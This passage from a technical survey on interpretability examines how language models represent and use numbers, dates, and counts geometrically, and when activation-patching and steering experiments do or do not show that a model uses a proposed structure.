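Kantamneni and Tegmark found that in GPT-J, attention heads, which move information between tokens, copy the helices for a and b to the last token. Layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for a + b, and later layers turn it into an answer. They suspect that the model uses identities like the one above, but they could not isolate that step. The evidence for a helix of the sum was weaker in Llama 3.1 8B.

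### A changed readout without a changed output

Zhang and Marin-Llobet (2026), in *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models*, tested a constant offset in two ways, only one of which involved the model's output. Their documents switched between English and German every three sentences and changed topic every four. A language timer and a topic timer count the sentences since the last switch of each kind. In the middle layers of ten language models, a linear decoder recovered the language timer with 90% accuracy and the topic timer with 49%, compared with 33% for guessing.

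Adding the difference between the average embeddings for a timer's starting and target values made the decoder return the target value in 94.2% of cases, compared with 6.6% for random displacements of equal length. Half the displacement changed the decoder's answer for the target timer in 47.6% of cases and left its answer for the other timer unchanged in 93.2%.

These percentages describe only the decoder, because the test did not run any later layer of the model. A decoder that chooses the nearest average would give a similar result almost by construction, because adding the difference between two averages to an embedding near the first moves it near the second.

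For the second test, Zhang and Marin-Llobet compared the models' probabilities for an English and a German next sentence with the same meaning. The models responded to the schedule. When a switch was due after three sentences, the log-odds of switching were 1.78 to 4.14 higher than under a four-sentence schedule, after allowing for how recently the language had changed.

Moving the language timer from 1 to 2 had no comparable effect. Relative to an equally long displacement of the topic timer, it changed the log-odds by between −0.033 and +0.029, with an average of −0.0046. The change was positive in five of the ten models.

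The intervention failed with one displacement at one token in one layer. Later layers could still compute the schedule from the earlier sentences, which the intervention did not change. Patching in a whole embedding from a document where the switch is due would show whether the embedding at this token and layer affects the next sentence at all.

### Steering by historical period

Displacements can change a model's writing, though this may be little evidence about the curve behind them. In *Time Travel Engine*, An, Liu and colleagues (2026) steered language models towards Old, Middle and Early Modern versions of English and Chinese. They had each model perform the same tasks while writing as if in each era, averaged the embeddings for that era, and subtracted the modern average. They also mixed in averages from real historical texts.

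A smooth curve through the resulting points then supplied a vector v(t) for any date t, including dates between two eras. During generation they changed each embedding h to

h + λ‖h‖ v(t)/‖v(t)‖,

with λ between 0.05 and 0.15. In the main model, Qwen2.5-14B, the Early Modern vector produced words such as "thou" and "hath", and the Old Chinese vector produced classical vocabulary and syntax.

An and colleagues conclude that the model encodes time as a continuous curve. The change in style is good evidence that the era vectors affect the output, but there are only four eras, and a smooth curve can pass through any four points. The formula also divides out the length of v(t), so only its direction matters. A stricter test would leave out the Early Modern texts, predict their position from the other three eras, and check whether steering toward that position produces Early Modern English.

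### Rotating a count to find the end of a line

The clearest case of a network applying a shift comes from text with a fixed line width. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line. The model has to count the characters on the current line, compare the count with the usual width, and determine whether the next word fits.

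After the second layer, a linear readout recovered the character count with an R² of 0.985. Yet the average embeddings for counts from 1 to 150 lay on a twisting curve, and six principal components explained 95% of their variance. Removing those six dimensions strongly affected the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. In a sentence with 42 characters on the current line, Gurnee and colleagues subtracted the average embedding for the actual count and added the average for another. Making this substitution within the six dimensions alone was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

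They then found attention heads that read the curve. An attention head multiplies the current token's embedding by one matrix and earlier tokens' embeddings by another, and attends most where the dot product of the results is largest. Before these multiplications, the vectors for a count and an equal line width had a cosine similarity of about 0.25. Afterwards, each count's vector pointed in almost the same direction as the vector for a slightly larger width. The head therefore attends to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full.

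A circle shows why this works. Let the count i lie at (cos ωi, sin ωi) and the width k at (cos ωk, sin ωk). If the head rotates the count by ωε, the dot product becomes

cos ω(k − i − ε),

which is largest when k exceeds i by ε, whatever the width. On a straight line the dot product would be proportional to ik, which simply grows with the count and has no peak near the end of the line.

Here the matrix is part of the network's weights, so nobody had to fit it. It applies the same shift to every count, as a linear action requires. The model uses several heads with different offsets because one head would give similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters. The evidence covers one model and one task.

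### A circle of months and a sum in base 10

A network can read values from a circular embedding without rotating it to compute an answer. For the question "what month is six months after August?", a linear map would rotate August halfway around the circle of months to February. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B instead calculates 8 + 6 = 14, then converts 14 to February.

They located the sum at the last token in layer 18, using subspaces trained to change the answer. Copying the contents of these subspaces from "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer February about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. Copying in the opposite direction made it answer 14 or 114 in more than 60% of cases, and never a month. Questions with sums of 9 and 21 also produced different numbers, although both sums mean September and would be at the same point on a circle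 of months.

The waves at that layer had periods that suit decimal numbers, such as 2, 5 and 10, rather than a period of 12. Just 28 neurons in the layer did most of the adding. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the layer's other neurons reduced it only to 86%.

When Engels and colleagues replaced an embedding's point on the circle of days or months with another point in early layers, the effect was almost as large as that of replacing the whole layer. This result is compatible with addition in base 10, because the network may read August from the circle and then convert it to 8. When a researcher supplies the embedding for x + δ, a correct answer shows that later layers read the new value, but not that the network would have used M(δ) to get from x to x + δ.

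### Half a day along the circle

If a rotation by a seventh of a circle moves Monday to Tuesday, the generator also predicts an embedding for the point halfway between them. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) moved embeddings gradually between days at layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B. The model's preferred answer passed through the intermediate days in order when the embeddings followed a curve fitted through the seven days, but jumped between days that are not neighbours when they followed a straight line.

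In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) repeated the experiment at layer 2 of the same model. Equal steps around the circle now had little effect near each day and a large effect between days, which suggests seven separate states. They expect the embedding at layer 28, which is close to the output, to represent the predicted answer rather than the day itself.

They also checked whether points between two days represent the time of day. Naming an hour in the sentence turned the day's embedding by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Moving Wednesday part of the way towards Thursday hardly changed the model's prediction of a train's departure hour. Moving it the same distance away from the circle, in a direction based on the difference between late and early hours, changed the prediction by one to two hours. For days of the week,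 the evidence therefore supports steps of whole days but not the fractional steps that a generator would add.

### Effects through unused pathways

An intervention can change the output a lot by triggering a computation that never happens in normal use, so a large effect doesn't prove that the model uses the structure. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show how this can happen when researchers patch only one direction of an embedding (*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*).

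Suppose the embedding is (1, 0) for one input and (−1, 0) for another, and the next layer reads only the second coordinate. Replacing (−1, 0) with (1, 0) doesn't change the output, but patching only the component along (1, 1)/√2 does. The two embeddings differ by √2 along that direction, so the patch adds (1, 1) to (−1, 0) and gives (0, 1). The output changes from 0 to 1 because the patch turns a difference in the first coordinate, which the next layer doesn't use, into a change in the second, which never varies naturally.

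Makelov and colleagues found an apparent case in GPT-2. A learned direction inside one layer seemed to encode the order of two names, although earlier work had found that this layer contributes little to the task. They consider the problem less likely when patching the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, argue that the test Makelov and colleagues propose also rejects correct explanations. The test removes the part of a direction that the next layer ignores and checks whether the effect survives. In Makelov and colleagues' toy network, the hidden values are (x, 0, x) and the output weights are (0, 2, 1), so only the third value carries the input to the output. Replacing that value for an input of 1 with its value for an input of 5 correctly changes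 the output to 5. After the removal, the same patch gives an output of only 1.8.

Wu and colleagues also point out that the interventions in GPT-2's layers produced the intended answer in at most 4.2% of cases, although the model solves the task 91.6% of the time. They reject the word "illusion" and regard any genuine examples as facts about how a network distributes information.

The dispute is partly about definitions, but the risk extends beyond this one method. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that three common kinds of intervention produced embeddings unlike natural ones. The difference is harmless if later layers ignore it, but it makes results misleading if it activates a pathway the model doesn't normally use. The researchers reduced the difference with a training penalty that keeps patched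 embeddings close to natural ones, without losing accuracy in a test on a large language model.

Tanyel and Ayvaz propose a simpler safeguard of comparing every partial patch with a patch of the whole embedding. They prove that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. If one part has three times the effect of the whole, the rest must push the output back by twice the whole's effect. In the toy example, the two directions contribute +1 and −1, so the whole has no effect.

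In one small model, a direction trained to make the answer as likely as possible had three times the effect of switching the entire input. Most of the excess disappeared across fourteen models when Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained directions to match the true effect. An effect larger than the true embedding's is therefore not stronger evidence that the model uses the structure.

Fitting a transition model by least squares never uses the network's output, so the fit can't favour directions with exaggerated effects. The model's predictions can still be unlike real embeddings, for example if it averages two different rotations. Researchers can check this by measuring how far each prediction lies from the nearest real embeddings. They should also look for effects larger than the true embedding's. On the modulo 2 task, Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix scores 1.11 against the true embedding's 0.98,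 though the difference is small and the two scores may come from different layers.

### Combining fit and effect

| Held-out fit | Effect of patching in the prediction | What a researcher can say |
|---|---|---|
| good | close to the true embedding's | The rule describes the embedding, and later layers respond to what it predicts. |
| good | little or none | The rule describes the embedding, but there is no evidence that later layers use what it predicts. |
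| poor | close to the true embedding's | The rule may capture the small part of the embedding that matters for this output. |
| poor | little or none | There is no support for this rule at this layer and token. |

In the first case, the researcher still can't conclude that the network applies the rule without evidence about its components, such as the attention heads that rotate the character count.

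When a rule fits the embeddings well but intervening with its predictions has no effect, intervening with the true embedding shows why. If that has no effect either, later layers don't use the variable at that place. If it does have an effect, the rule leaves out the part they use, which may have too little variance to lower R² noticeably. Either explanation could apply to the timer offsets and to the logarithmic pattern that Cacioli found in late layers, where intervening had little effect.

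The fit can plausibly be poor and the effect still strong when the output depends on a few directions with little variance. In AlexNet's deeper layers, for example, the maps that best preserved the labels were not those that best predicted the features. The effect could also come from a pathway the model doesn't normally use, so the checks for unnatural embeddings are most important in this case.

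When both fit and effect are poor, the researcher can again check the effect of the true embedding. If it changes the output as expected, the variable matters at that location, and a different rule may describe it. If it doesn't, the researcher should try another layer or token.
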